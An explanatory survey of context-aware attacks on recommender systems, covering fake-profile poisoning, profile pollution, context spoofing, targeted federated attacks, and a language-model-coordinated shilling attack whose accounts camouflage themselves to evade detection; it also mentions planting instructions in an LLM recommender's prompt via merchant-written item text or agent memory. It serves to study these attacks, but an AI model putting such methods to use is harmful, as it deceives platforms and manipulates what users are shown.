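# Context-aware attacks on recommender systems and other systems that adapt to their situation

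## How recommenders use context and where an attacker can reach it

A recommender system predicts which items (films, products, restaurants) a person will want and shows the ones that score highest. A context-aware recommender also uses the person's situation, such as the time, place, device and most recent clicks. A context-aware attack exploits this by giving the system false information about the situation, or by planting manipulated data that will affect recommendations when a particular situation occurs.

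Food delivery shows why recommenders use context. Someone who opens a delivery app near the office on Tuesday morning probably wants coffee, and the same person at home on Friday evening may want ramen. *BASM* (2022), which presents a model for online food ordering, uses the platform Ele.me as its example of preferences that differ widely between times and places. *GCRank* (2026), on ranking takeout orders, starts from a user's average taste and adjusts it for the current time and location. It learns this adjustment as a transformation because dividing the data finely by hour and district leaves too little in each cell.

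### From two inputs to three

A conventional recommender estimates a function with two inputs,

$$R: \text{Users} \times \text{Items} \rightarrow \text{Ratings},$$

and uses it to fill in the ratings that nobody has given yet. A "rating" can be a number of stars, but an order or a click serves too. Adomavicius, Mobasher and colleagues (2011), in *Context-Aware Recommender Systems*, add a third input:

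$$R: \text{Users} \times \text{Items} \times \text{Contexts} \rightarrow \text{Ratings}.$$

The training records grow by one field to match, from (user, item, rating) to (user, item, context, rating).

Researchers do not agree on what counts as context. Adomavicius and colleagues cite a comparison of some 150 definitions from different fields that did not settle on one. Mateos and Bellogín, in *A Systematic Literature Review of Recent Advances on Context-Aware Recommender Systems*, find no consensus among recommender researchers either. The definition they report as the most cited, by Abowd and Dey, includes any information that characterises the situation of a person, place or object. This is too broad for studying attacks, because it would include a user's age or a restaurant's cuisine. It is more useful to define context as information about the situation of one decision, such as time,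 place, device or recent actions, as distinct from the lasting identity of the user and the item.

An app can learn a user's context by asking (for example, whether dinner is a romantic date or a business meal), by reading the phone's sensors, or by inferring the occasion from behaviour. According to *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026), most research has relied on variables that a designer fixed in advance. The paper instead uses a language model to infer context from the user's behavioural record.

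Adomavicius and colleagues sort the standard designs by the stage at which context comes in. With contextual prefiltering, the system selects the records that match the current context and runs an ordinary two-input recommender on only those. To recommend a film for Saturday, it uses only Saturday ratings. The records that share one context value form a context slice, and slices shrink quickly as the context becomes more specific. Few people have rated a film that they saw with a girlfriend, in a cinema, on a Saturday, so the system may have to fall back on a coarser slice, such as the whole weekend. Small slices also help an attacker, because the same number of fake ratings makes up a larger share of the data. Twenty fake ratings are 0.1% of a data set of 20,000 but 10% of a slice of 200.

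In contextual postfiltering, an ordinary recommender scores every item using all the data, and a final step then removes or demotes items that don't suit the context. Adomavicius and colleagues describe a comparison by Panniello and colleagues on several e-commerce data sets, where the results depended on how that final step worked. Postfiltering that weighted each predicted rating by the item's probability of relevance in the context performed better than exact prefiltering, which performed better than postfiltering that removed the improbable items.

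The remaining design, contextual modelling, puts context inside the scoring function. Of the 90 studies from 2014 to 2024 that Mateos and Bellogín reviewed, 82 used contextual modelling, 10 used postfiltering and 7 used prefiltering (some used more than one). These figures only cover published research, and companies may well use other designs.

### Inside a factorization machine

The factorization machine is probably the easiest contextual model to take apart. Rendle (2010), in *Factorization Machines*, introduced it as a general predictor for very sparse data, and Rendle, Gantner and colleagues (2011), in *Fast context-aware recommendations with factorization machines*, applied it to context. Its input is a long list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, nearly all of them zero, which describes one possible recommendation. Its score is

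$$\hat{y}(x) = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i+1}^{n} \langle v_i, v_j\rangle x_i x_j .$$

If the list contains just three ones, for a user $u$, an item $i$ and a context $c$, the sum shrinks to

$$\hat{y}(u,i,c) = w_0 + w_u + w_i + w_c + \langle v_u, v_i\rangle + \langle v_u, v_c\rangle + \langle v_i, v_c\rangle .$$

The first term is a general baseline. The next three measure how generously this user rates, how highly users in general rate this restaurant, and how high ratings tend to be in this context. Each $v$ is a short list of learned numbers, and the angle brackets stand for a dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. $\langle v_u, v_i\rangle$ measures how much this user likes this restaurant, $\langle v_u, v_c\rangle$ how this user's ratings change with the context, and $\langle v_i, v_c\rangle$ how the restaurant's ratings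 change with it, for example on a Friday evening.

The factorization machine uses dot products instead of learning one weight per pair because most pairs never occur in the data. In Rendle's example, Alice has not rated *Star Trek*, so a separate weight for that pair would stay at zero. The factorization machine can still estimate it because Alice has rated *Star Wars* and another user's ratings suggest that the two films are alike. Data about one pair affect the estimates for related pairs, and fake data should do the same. Invented Friday ratings for one restaurant would also change the numbers that describe Friday, which the model uses to compute every other restaurant's Friday score.

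The equation also shows how context changes a ranking. Compare two restaurants $i$ and $j$ for the same user at the same moment:

$$\hat{y}(u,i,c) - \hat{y}(u,j,c) = (w_i - w_j) + \langle v_u, v_i - v_j\rangle + \langle v_c, v_i - v_j\rangle .$$

The terms $w_c$ and $\langle v_u, v_c\rangle$ cancel because they are the same for both restaurants, so context affects the order of the list only through the last term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that general popularity and personal taste together put a ramen bar 0.1 ahead of a café, and that $v_i - v_j = (0.4, -0.2)$. In the evening, with $v_c = (0.5, -0.1)$, the last term is 0.22 and the ramen bar leads by 0.32. In the morning, with $v_c = (-0.6, 0.3)$, the last term is −0.30 and the café leads by 0.20. An attacker who can make the system use the morning's context vector in the evening can therefore reverse the ranking without changing any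 ratings.

Real inputs contain more than three nonzero values. Rendle's worked example also includes a weighted list of the other films a user has rated, the date in months, and the last film rated before the current one. Because the weights in the list add up to 1, a false entry adds its own signal and also dilutes the genuine entries. If a user has rated three films, a false fourth rating cuts the weight of each genuine entry from a third to a quarter.

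Some context, such as the hour or the temperature, is continuous. *Factorization Machines for Data with Implicit Feedback* (2018) got better accuracy in preliminary experiments by sorting continuous context into a few bins. A false reading then has no effect unless it falls in a different bin from the true value, in which case it has the full effect of that bin.

### One order, from phone to training set

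For the Friday order, the phone sends the account name, coordinates and device type to the server at 19:40. The server adds the time from its own clock and perhaps the weather from an outside feed. It fetches the user's past orders and collects the nearby restaurants, with their ratings and descriptions. A model trained on everyone's records, perhaps the night before, scores the restaurants and returns a list. The user orders ramen, the server logs the order with its context, and the next training run includes it.

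Anyone who can open accounts can tamper with a recommender's training data. Data poisoning means adding or changing data from which a model learns, usually through fake profiles, which are accounts with invented ratings, clicks or visits, created to influence the recommender. This was formerly called a shilling attack. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Recommender Systems*, stress that poisoning biases the model itself, so it affects many users over a long period. Citing earlier work, they also state that marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay suffer from such attacks daily, for instance when a seller pays people a small fee per fraudulent rating. This claim is about attempted attacks and doesn't establish how much they changed anyone's recommendations.

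The user's own history is harder for an attacker to reach. Profile pollution means altering a real user's recorded history to change that user's recommendations. *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders* (2022) lists malware, content injected into web pages, and cross-site request forgery as ways to do this. In cross-site request forgery, one website causes a visitor's browser to send requests to another site where the visitor is logged in. The attacker doesn't need many fake accounts. But *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) points out that relying on forged requests makes the attack hard to carry out at scale, and that it doesn't work on item-to-item recommenders, because an item has no browsing history to pollute.

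Context perturbation is a change to the context that a model receives when it makes a decision. Anyone can misreport the location of their own phone, but the immediate result is odd recommendations on that phone. To falsify someone else's context, an attacker has to intercept traffic between the user and the server or control the user's device. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) concedes that interception may be hardly feasible, since authentication and encryption generally protect the channel. It proposes malware that alters cookies on the user's device as a more realistic route, and argues that such changes are harder to notice than false clicks. The damage is then limited by how often the infected user uses the system, which the attacker does not control.

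Shared sources of context are more worrying targets than single phones because a false feed would mislead every user who depends on it. Adomavicius and colleagues describe a service that would not recommend beer gardens in the rain, and a music player that took weather and traffic data from online feeds. Power grids face a similar risk. *Checking DER Commands Against Grid Context Catches Credentialed Attacks Static Checks Miss* (2026) tests, in simulation, a security check that evaluates commands to small energy devices using the hour, the price, the load and the sunlight. It acknowledges that an attacker who could falsify the measurements or the price feed could choose the context the check uses.

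The remaining input is the item description. Recommenders built on language models include this text in the prompt, the written input from which the model produces its answer. Merchants legitimately write the descriptions, so an attack through them requires no break-in. *GuardAgent* (2026) identifies profit-driven merchants as the usual attackers in this research. *VirusCascade* (2026) describes how published attacks moved from ratings to item text and then to what a recommending agent stores in memory.

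These entry points overlap. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) makes the usual distinction between poisoning, which happens at training time, and profile pollution, which happens at testing time, when the finished model is in use. But the server logs the Friday order, so if the location was false, it reaches the model twice, first as live context and later as training data. Recent clicks also fit two categories, since they belong to the user's history and describe the present situation. For example, Nguyen and colleagues classify a temporary change to a user's browsing history under "adversarial attacks" and the manipulation of browsing history under profile pollution, though it is hard to see much difference between the two.

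### Goals, knowledge and measures of success

Most attackers in this literature want promotion, which means getting the system to recommend a target item more often. Demotion means getting it to recommend an item less often, usually a competitor's product. General degradation aims to make all recommendations worse so that users lose faith in the service. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, attribute promotion and demotion mainly to individual vendors and degradation to rival platforms. They note that an attacker may target only a distinct group of users. *Spattack* (2025) considers targeted attacks more harmful in practice because they can go unnoticed. This seems right, since users will complain if a service suddenly gives everyone bad recommendations.

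Wang and colleagues write the poisoner's task as two nested problems. In slightly simplified notation, $D$ is the genuine data, $D_M$ the malicious data and $\Theta$ the model's learned numbers:

$$D_M^{*} = \arg\max_{D_M} \; \text{Gain}(\Theta^{*}) \quad \text{where} \quad \Theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\Theta} \; \text{Error}(\Theta;\, D, D_M).$$

The inner problem is ordinary training, in which the recommender fits whatever data it has. The outer problem is the attacker's search for the data that will make this training produce the result most useful to the attacker. Solving the outer problem exactly would require retraining the victim's model repeatedly, which an outsider can't do. The attacker instead trains a surrogate model that imitates the victim's, plans the manipulation on it, and hopes the manipulation also works on the real system.

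The quality of the surrogate depends on what the attacker knows. Some studies assume complete knowledge of the model. Others treat it as a black box but still give the attacker the data. *Spattack* criticises earlier attacks for presupposing all or much of the interaction history, which real services keep private or scattered. *GuardAgent* assumes less: public interactions, item descriptions, and the ability to probe the system repeatedly and adjust. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021) builds its surrogate without any real training data. Context makes the attacker's problem harder in one respect, because public reviews show who liked what but seldom show the hour and place of each order, which an attack on Friday evenings would need.

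For promotion the standard measure of success is the hit ratio, the share of users whose recommendation list contains the target item. If $L_k(u)$ is the list of $k$ items that user $u$ sees, then for a target item $t$

$$\text{HR}@k(t) = \frac{\text{number of users } u \text{ with } t \in L_k(u)}{\text{number of users}} .$$

An attacker who wants to demote an item tries to lower its hit ratio. The item's rank is a finer measure, because a rise from place 400 to place 12 leaves the hit ratio of a ten-item list at zero. For attacks meant to degrade recommendations in general, researchers measure the loss of accuracy.

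Averages can hide an attack on one context. Suppose that 5% of all lists go out on Friday evenings, and that an attack raises the share of those lists that include the target restaurant from 1% to 31%, while its share of the other lists stays at 1%. The overall figure rises from 1% to 2.5%, which could be mistaken for an ordinary increase in popularity. The attack would look weak in an evaluation that reports only the overall hit ratio, even though it put the restaurant in almost a third of the Friday evening lists it targeted.

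Systems that learn while they run call for a different measure. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that sees a context, picks one of several options (called arms), observes the reward for that option only, and learns from it. Its regret over $T$ rounds is the reward lost by not having chosen the best option each time:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ r(x_t, a_t^{*}) - r(x_t, a_t) \big],$$

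where $x_t$ is the context in round $t$, $a_t$ the option chosen, $a_t^{*}$ the best one available and $r$ the expected reward. Hit ratio and rank describe what appears on a screen, while regret counts lost reward. In an offline experiment all of them are results of a simulation, and a high hit ratio there is no evidence that a live service would have shown the item or that anyone would have bought it.

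### Two meanings of "context-aware attack"

The term "context-aware attack" has two meanings. In one, the attacker falsifies the context, for example by using malware to alter the cookies a recommender uses to determine a user's situation. In the other, the attacker reads the context, which may be accurate, to choose when or whom to attack.

*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) uses the term in the second sense. Its attack on OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, reads the vehicle's internal messages and uses them to calculate quantities such as the time gap to the car ahead. When the state matches an entry in a table of critical situations, the attack corrupts the gas and brake commands. The same logic appears in recommendation research under another name. In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018)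 show that an attacker can force a bandit to pick a particular option in one chosen context by slightly altering rewards in the training data, without changing the context itself.

An attacker can supply false context and also use real context to plan the attack. For example, an attacker who knows that a restaurant's customers come on Friday evenings can use fake accounts to claim visits at that time.

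The phrase "context-aware attack" has no settled meaning, and "context" has its own meanings in computer vision. In *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (2021), an object's context is the other objects in the same picture. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023) uses the word for the area around a target as seen from the air. Much of the work relevant to recommenders uses other names, such as shilling, profile pollution or poisoning of bandits, so a search for "context-aware attack" alone would miss it.

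Language models add another meaning of "context", the one most easily confused with the others. A model's context window holds the text it can use when it produces an answer. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) defines the context of an AI agent at time $t$ as $c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)$: the user's prompt, external data, fixed knowledge and the interaction history. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) applies the same definition to agents that browse the web. In these papers, "context manipulation" can mean planting an instruction in any part of the context that an attacker can reach, including memories that the agent later retrieves, whether or not the instruction concerns time or place. Both meanings apply when a recommender built on a language model writes "Friday, 19:40, near the station" into its prompt. That line describes a situation, and it sits in the context window next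 to a restaurant description written by the restaurant's owner.

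## Fake profiles aimed at one context or one group of users

Suppose that a restaurant has 2,000 genuine ratings with an average of 3.5 stars. Customers gave 40 of these ratings on weekend evenings, and those 40 also average 3.5. An attacker now opens twenty accounts and uses each one to give the restaurant five stars on a weekend evening. The overall average becomes

$$\frac{2000 \times 3.5 + 20 \times 5}{2020} \approx 3.51,$$

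while the weekend-evening average becomes

$$\frac{40 \times 3.5 + 20 \times 5}{60} = 4.0 .$$

Adding $k$ fake ratings of $r$ stars to $n$ genuine ratings with average $m$ shifts the average by $k(r-m)/(n+k)$. Raising the overall average to 4.0 would take 1,000 fake five-star ratings, fifty times as many as for the slice, because the full data set is fifty times the size.

The higher average only counts on weekend evenings. If those evenings account for 2% of all recommendation lists, as they do of the ratings, the average gain over all lists is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 stars. In a recommender that ignored context, the same twenty ratings would add about 0.015 stars to the restaurant's score on every list, so targeting one context gives the attacker slightly less influence in total. The attacker can still benefit, because lists have a cut-off. If a restaurant needs 3.9 stars to make the top ten,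 the 3.51 it would have in the recommender that ignored context is too low for any list, but the 4.0 it has on weekend evenings is enough for those lists.

This arithmetic applies to exact prefiltering, where the system averages only the ratings in the slice. If the system falls back on ratings from the whole weekend, and the restaurant has 200 genuine ones averaging 3.5, the twenty fake ratings raise the average only to 3.64.

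### How the effect leaks into other contexts

Most published context-aware recommenders use a scoring function instead of averaging slices, and many contexts share the function's learned parameters. Part of the effect of a fake weekend rating therefore spreads to other times.

The factorization machine shows how. Suppose that it trains in small steps, each of which reduces the squared error on one record. For a fake record with rating $r$ and current prediction $\hat{y}$, let $e = r - \hat{y}$. The step changes the restaurant's learned numbers as follows:

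$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta e, \qquad v_i \leftarrow v_i + \eta e\,(v_f + v_c),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size, $f$ is the fake account and $c$ is the weekend evening. For a genuine user $u$ in some other context $c'$, these two changes raise the restaurant's predicted rating by approximately

$$\eta e \big[\, 1 + \langle v_f + v_c,\; v_u + v_{c'} \rangle \,\big].$$

The 1 comes from the restaurant's general popularity, which the model uses at all hours. The dot product is larger when the other context resembles the weekend evening. With invented vectors of $(0.5, -0.1)$ for the evening and $(-0.6, 0.3)$ for the morning, and without the two user vectors, the bracket is 1.26 in the evening and 0.67 in the morning. The morning score therefore rises a little over half as much as the evening score.

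Further training should shrink this leak, because the restaurant's 1,960 genuine ratings from other times pull its general popularity back down. How much remains depends on the model and the data. Defenders can also use shared numbers, by combining the estimate for a small slice with estimates based on more data.

### Where the restriction enters the attacker's problem

In the two-level problem that a poisoner faces, the restriction enters at the outer level, where the attacker searches for the best fake data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems*, write this level in a form that shows whom the attacker wants to reach:

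$$\max_{D_f}\; O(M_{\theta^*},\, U_r,\, i) \quad \text{with} \quad |U_f| \le N .$$

Here $D_f$ is the fake data, $M_{\theta^*}$ is the recommender with parameters $\theta^*$ learned from the real and fake data together, and $i$ is the target item. The attacker can create at most $N$ fake users, so $|U_f| \le N$. The objective $O$ is usually the hit ratio over all real users $U_r$. To attack one group, the attacker replaces $U_r$ with a smaller set $U_t$. The training step stays the same, because the platform still trains on everyone's data.

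A restriction to a context works the same way, except that the set now contains pairs of users and contexts:

$$\max_{D_f} \sum_{(u,c) \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[\, i \in L_k(u, c;\, \theta^*) \,\big].$$

The indicator equals 1 when item $i$ appears in the list of $k$ items that user $u$ sees in context $c$. For the restaurant, $S$ pairs every user with the weekend evenings. The attacker also has to choose a context for every fake record, as well as a user, an item and a rating.

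An attack aimed at a group, such as horror fans, manipulates the same people's lists all week, while an attack aimed at a context, such as weekend evenings, can affect everyone's lists but only at those times. The published work below is about groups and applies to contexts only by analogy.

### From horror fans to individual users

In 2005, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues described the segment attack, which aims fake profiles at a particular group of users. To push a new horror film to horror fans, the attacker gives each fake profile top ratings for that film and for several horror films that fans already like, and bottom ratings for other films chosen at random. If the recommender counts two films as similar when the same people rate both highly, it will then count the new film as similar to the fans' favourites. The attacker needs only a rough idea of what horror fans watch, and no private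 data. The attack relies on an attribute of the items, in this case genre, and ignores when and where people watch.

Wang and colleagues used the segment attack as a baseline on MovieLens-1M, a public set of about a million film ratings from some 6,000 people. They targeted users who were hard to influence and had watched one to nine films in the target film's category. Among 50 such users, the film appeared in no top-ten lists before the attack and in one afterwards. Among 500 target users, the segment attack put the film in 15% of the lists. A cruder attack that filled the fake profiles with random items put it in 10%, so most of the effect in that group didn't depend on choosing the right films to accompany the target.

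Their own method, Uplift-guided Budget Allocation (UBA), decides how many fake profiles to spend on each target user. "Uplift" is a marketing term for the difference that a promotion makes to a customer's behaviour. In UBA it means the rise in the chance that a user sees the target item when the attacker adds fake profiles resembling that user. If $t_u$ is the number of fake profiles for user $u$ and $Y_u(t_u)$ is the resulting chance, the attacker solves

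$$\max \sum_{u \in U_t} Y_u(t_u) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{u \in U_t} t_u \le N .$$

How an attacker divides fake profiles among target users can greatly change the result. In an invented example, one, two and three profiles give Anna a 0%, 10% and 60% chance of seeing the item, and give Ben 30%, 35% and 40%. With four profiles, an even split yields 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45 expected hits. An attacker who places each profile where it adds the most at that step gives the first three to Ben and the last to Anna, which yields 0.40. Three for Anna and one for Ben yields 0.90. UBA finds such allocations with dynamic programming, the standard technique for the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a limit.

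The attacker still has to estimate the chances. If a surrogate model is available, UBA simulates the attack on it about ten times for each budget and counts how often the item reaches the user's list. Without a surrogate, UBA counts paths through the data. A path runs from the user to an item the user liked, from there to another person who liked it, and from that person to the target item. The number of such paths is

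$$P(u,i) = \sum_{w \text{ likes } i} |I_u \cap I_w| ,$$

where $I_u$ is the set of items that $u$ liked. Suppose that three genuine fans of a film share two, five and one liked films with Anna, which makes eight paths. A fake profile that copies twelve of Anna's liked films and adds the target film brings the count to twenty. Wang and colleagues found that this count rises almost in step with the scores of a matrix factorization model, a standard recommender that multiplies a learned vector for the user by one for the item. They therefore estimate the chance as $\alpha P^\beta$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ tuned to fit. Both estimates ignore how profiles made for one target user affect the others. Wang and colleagues leave that problem open, though it could matter a good deal when target users have similar tastes.

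The results suggest that choosing a target group matters more than dividing the budget well. On the same 50 MovieLens users, when the attacker could see a fifth of the interaction data, an existing attack called AIA got the film into one user's top ten. When Wang and colleagues simply aimed AIA at the 50 users, it reached ten of them, and with UBA and a surrogate it reached thirteen. The gap between those last two results was similar or somewhat larger for two other attacks. In the group of 500, though, an older method called DADA, which favours users who are easy to influence, got the film into 55% of top-twenty lists without UBA, the same share as AIA with UBA.

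An attacker could probably extend UBA to contexts by estimating the uplift of a fake rating separately for, say, Friday evening and Tuesday morning, and splitting the budget accordingly. Wang and colleagues did not try this. They selected users by the category of films they had watched, which is part of a user's long-term history, not their current context.

### Reaching one group and sparing the others

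UBA is designed to reach the target users, but not to avoid affecting everyone else. *Spattack* does both in a federated recommender, where each phone keeps its owner's history and the vector that describes the owner's taste. The phone trains on this private data and sends the server only gradients, which are suggested changes to the shared numbers that describe the items. An attacker who controls some of the phones can send invented gradients directly, without creating fake ratings.

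The attacker defines the target group as everyone who has interacted with all the items on a short list. To sell health supplements to older people, for example, the attacker might list medications and walking canes. The attacker can't see who these people are, so each malicious phone builds two kinds of imitation user, one that likes the listed items and dislikes the supplement, and one that likes randomly chosen items. The phone then computes changes to the supplement's vector that would raise its score for the first kind and lower it for the second, and sends those changes to the server.

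This basic version failed completely. In tests on MovieLens-1M and on data from the game platform Steam, it put the target items in nobody's top ten. The groups overlap, since younger people buy medication too, so the imitation users came out alike and the two sets of changes worked against each other. *Spattack* therefore adds a penalty that pushes the two imitations apart:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max\big(0,\; \delta - \lVert \tilde{u}^{t} - \tilde{u}^{n} \rVert \big)^2 .$$

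The penalty is zero once the vectors $\tilde{u}^{t}$ and $\tilde{u}^{n}$, for the target and non-target imitations, are at least $\delta$ apart. The attack also extends the short list with similar items, moves the target item's vector towards them, and adjusts the weights on promotion and demotion according to the item's current rank for each imitation. Removing the penalty cut success on the target group's top-five lists in MovieLens-1M from 100% to 28%. Removing the adjustable weights had the same effect there and cut success to zero on Steam.

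On MovieLens-1M, the full attack used about six phones, or 0.1% of the total. It got the target items into the top five of every target user who had not already interacted with them, and of 3.8% of the other users. With lists of ten, it reached 12.3% of the other users. The attack was much less selective elsewhere. On Steam, it again reached the whole target group, but it also put the items in the top tens of 58% of the other users. Most earlier attacks were less selective, and two of them reached every user in MovieLens-1M even with lists of five. But for top tens on Steam, an earlier attack called PIECKUEA was more selective than *Spattack*, reaching 77% of the target users and only 4% of the others.

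The target groups seem to have been small. Most of the partial success rates for the smaller MovieLens-100K data set are sevenths, such as 42.86% (3/7) and 85.71% (6/7), so the group there may have had as few as seven members. A 100% success rate on that data set could therefore mean that the attack reached only seven users.

*Spattack* also combines the two results into one score, which for equal weights is

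$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ER}(\text{target}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \text{ER}(\text{others})\big),$$

where ER is the share of users shown the target item, leaving out those who had already interacted with it. An attack that reaches nobody scores 50%, and so does an attack that reaches everybody, so the two separate numbers are more useful than the combined one. The same would apply to a test of an attack on one context.

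*Spattack* uses only what users have interacted with, not their situation. A context would probably be harder to isolate than a group, because the same people order on Tuesday and on Saturday. Pushing two imitation users apart therefore wouldn't help, and the attacker would have to use the numbers that describe the context.

### Fake users with an age and an occupation

Some recommenders use facts about the user, such as age, gender and occupation, along with the ratings. A fake profile with only ratings is incomplete for such a system. If the attacker fills in the missing facts at random, the profile may look odd, for example a retired man with a teenager's taste in films. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) addresses this problem by extending an earlier attack, Leg-UP.

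Leg-UP trains two neural networks against each other. A generator produces fake ratings and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. In a separate stage, the generator learns to raise the target item's score on a surrogate model. Wang and Du take the personal facts from real users and let them steer the generator. If $h$ is the output of a layer in the generator and $c$ is a short vector computed from age, gender and occupation, the layer's output becomes

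$$h' = h + \alpha\big(\gamma(c) \odot h + \beta(c)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The learned functions $\gamma$ and $\beta$ stretch and shift the output to suit the person described, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly. The discriminator sees the ratings and the facts together, so it learns to judge whether these ratings are plausible for this kind of user.

Wang and Du tested the attack on MovieLens-100K, adding 50 fake users to 943 real ones, with at most 36 ratings in each fake profile. They picked five target films at random, none of which appeared in any top-five list before the attack. The attack worked best on one film, which two versions of the new generator put in 57% and 52% of the lists. The Leg-UP generator, given the same information, put it in 30%. A shortcut that avoids retraining the surrogate model each time raised the best figure to 61%.

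These high figures depend on the choice of recommender. The attacker's surrogate was a copy of the recommender under attack with only the final stage replaced. That recommender also computes each film's description from everyone's ratings of it, so a fake rating immediately affects what all users see. The best reported figure against a different model, which mixes ratings and personal facts early on, was 13% on the same data and 41% on a sample from MovieLens-1M. Against a variant in which the personal facts have their own direct route to the prediction, it was below 0.5% on both. On these other models, the attack worked only at certain points in the generator's training and had little or no effect at most of the points tested. When Wang and Du removed the personal facts from the fake profiles and tried the profiles on recommenders that use only ratings, they were ineffective.

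Age and occupation are lasting attributes, so this attack doesn't use situational context either. Wang and Du attach one set of facts to a whole profile, while context changes from one rating to the next. The generator could in principle take the hour or the weather as input, but it would have to learn which films a person watches at which times, and the attacker would need data that show this.

### Promotion through a second item

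All of these attacks are harder on a large platform because they need more fake accounts. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *IndirectAD* that attackers have typically needed fake accounts equal to more than 1% of the user base to change recommendations noticeably, and 1% is 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. They try to reduce this to 0.05%, or 500 accounts.

Their method promotes the target item through a second item, which they call the trigger. An attacker who wants to sell an obscure cookbook to crime-novel readers will find it hard to push the cookbook directly. It is easier to push another crime novel and make it appear that people who buy the novel also buy the cookbook. To choose the trigger, the attacker runs one round of the attack for each candidate item on a surrogate model and measures how much the attack's loss falls. The item with the largest fall becomes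 the trigger. The attacker then puts both items in the fake profiles and adjusts the other entries to minimize

$$\alpha L_{\text{target}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{trigger}},$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ in the main experiments. Testing all 20,679 items in an Amazon books data set as triggers took about three hours and 24 minutes. Testing only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and kept 95.5% of the effect.

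The trigger helped. With ten fake accounts on the Amazon books data, the target book appeared in the top twenty recommendations for 1.14% of the target users, a cluster with similar histories. An earlier attack, also with ten fake accounts, reached none of them. When Mao and colleagues chose the trigger by comparing its current rank among target users with its rank among everyone else, the attack reached 0.53%, so this much simpler method kept about half of the gain. The attack also worked better on users with similar tastes. When the targets were a random third of all users, the full method reached only 0.40% of them.

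These effects are tiny in absolute terms. In the main comparison on the books data, every nonzero hit ratio is a multiple of 1/1,050, so 1.14% may mean 12 people out of 1,050. In a further test on the same data, where the target book reached 0.36% of lists, its average position after the attack was around 20,340 out of 20,679. The attack moved the book to the top for a few users and left it near the bottom for nearly everyone else. That might be enough for an attacker who needs a handful of buyers, but it doesn't come close to controlling what the group sees.

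The evidence is weakest for the smallest budget, 0.05%, which on MovieLens-1M amounts to a single fake account. For one of the three recommenders tested, the hit ratio was 5.82% without an attack and 6.20% with it. But in the companion experiment at the higher budget, the hit ratio without an attack was 5.36%, so the two runs without an attack differ by more than the apparent effect of the single account.

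*IndirectAD* selects users by their past interactions and items by how easy they are to promote. It doesn't use context, though an attacker could presumably choose a trigger that people buy mainly on certain occasions, such as ice cream on hot days.

### Attacks planned by language-model agents

Except for *Spattack*, which computes new gradients in every training round, the attacks described so far fix their fake profiles before the platform trains on them. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, let language models change the plan during the attack. The "group" in the title refers to the cooperating fake accounts, and the attack is meant to reach users in general.

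One model coordinates the fake accounts and assigns each a role in each round. A "Profiler" rates ordinary items to find out whether the platform accepts its activity. A "Camouflageur" builds up an inconspicuous history, a "Sniper" promotes the target item, and an "Inactive" account does nothing. The coordinator keeps a trust score and a risk score for each account. A rating within one star of the item's usual rating adds one point to the account's trust, and a rating further away adds half a point to its risk. Giving five stars to a restaurant that usually gets 3.5 would therefore add half a point of risk. When an account's risk becomes high, the coordinator rests it and gives its work to another account.

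The coordinator also uses the first rounds to identify the type of recommender. If direct ratings of the target item improve its rank, the coordinator assumes that the system compares user and item vectors, and continues to promote the item directly. If they don't, it assumes that the system is graph-based and passes information along chains of users and items. The accounts then add ratings of "bridge" items that genuine fans of the target item have rated, which connects the target to more people.

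On MovieLens-100K, with a matrix factorization recommender and an unpopular target film, the attack put the film in 4.0% of top-ten lists, compared with 0.18% without an attack and 1.36% for the best earlier method. On the Amazon data, also with matrix factorization, the attack reached 1.6% and the best earlier method 0.6%. The attack was roughly three times as effective as earlier methods in these tests, but more than 95% of top-ten lists still did not include the target.

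Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack that reacts to the platform's defences and the item's current rank. Its coordinator doesn't use the time of day, or the location or device of the people who receive the recommendations. The coordinator would also get poorer feedback on a real service than in a simulation, because the attacker can only read a rank from lists that the app displays, and an unpopular item may not appear in any of them for many rounds. The platform also has to retrain before a round of fake ratings can have its full effect.

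### What the attacks assume

The attacker sees much more data in some attacks than in others. When Wang and colleagues made 10% of the interactions visible, AIA with UBA and a surrogate reached 22% of the target users' top-ten lists, and with 80% visible it reached 34%. This suggests that a partial view is enough for a moderately successful attack. *IndirectAD* gives the attacker half of the data. The federated attack needs no ratings from genuine users, but the attacker has to take part in the training and read the shared model in every round. In the agent-planned attack, the attacker doesn't need to know how the recommender works internally, but does need to know who rated what in order to choose bridge items.

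In most of this work, the attacker's data come from the same source as the victim's. Mao and colleagues argue that this is realistic because companies such as Amazon have published parts of their data, but they concede that data from an unrelated platform might work less well. The assumption is harder to defend for data about context, because delivery companies have little reason to publish the time and place of each order.

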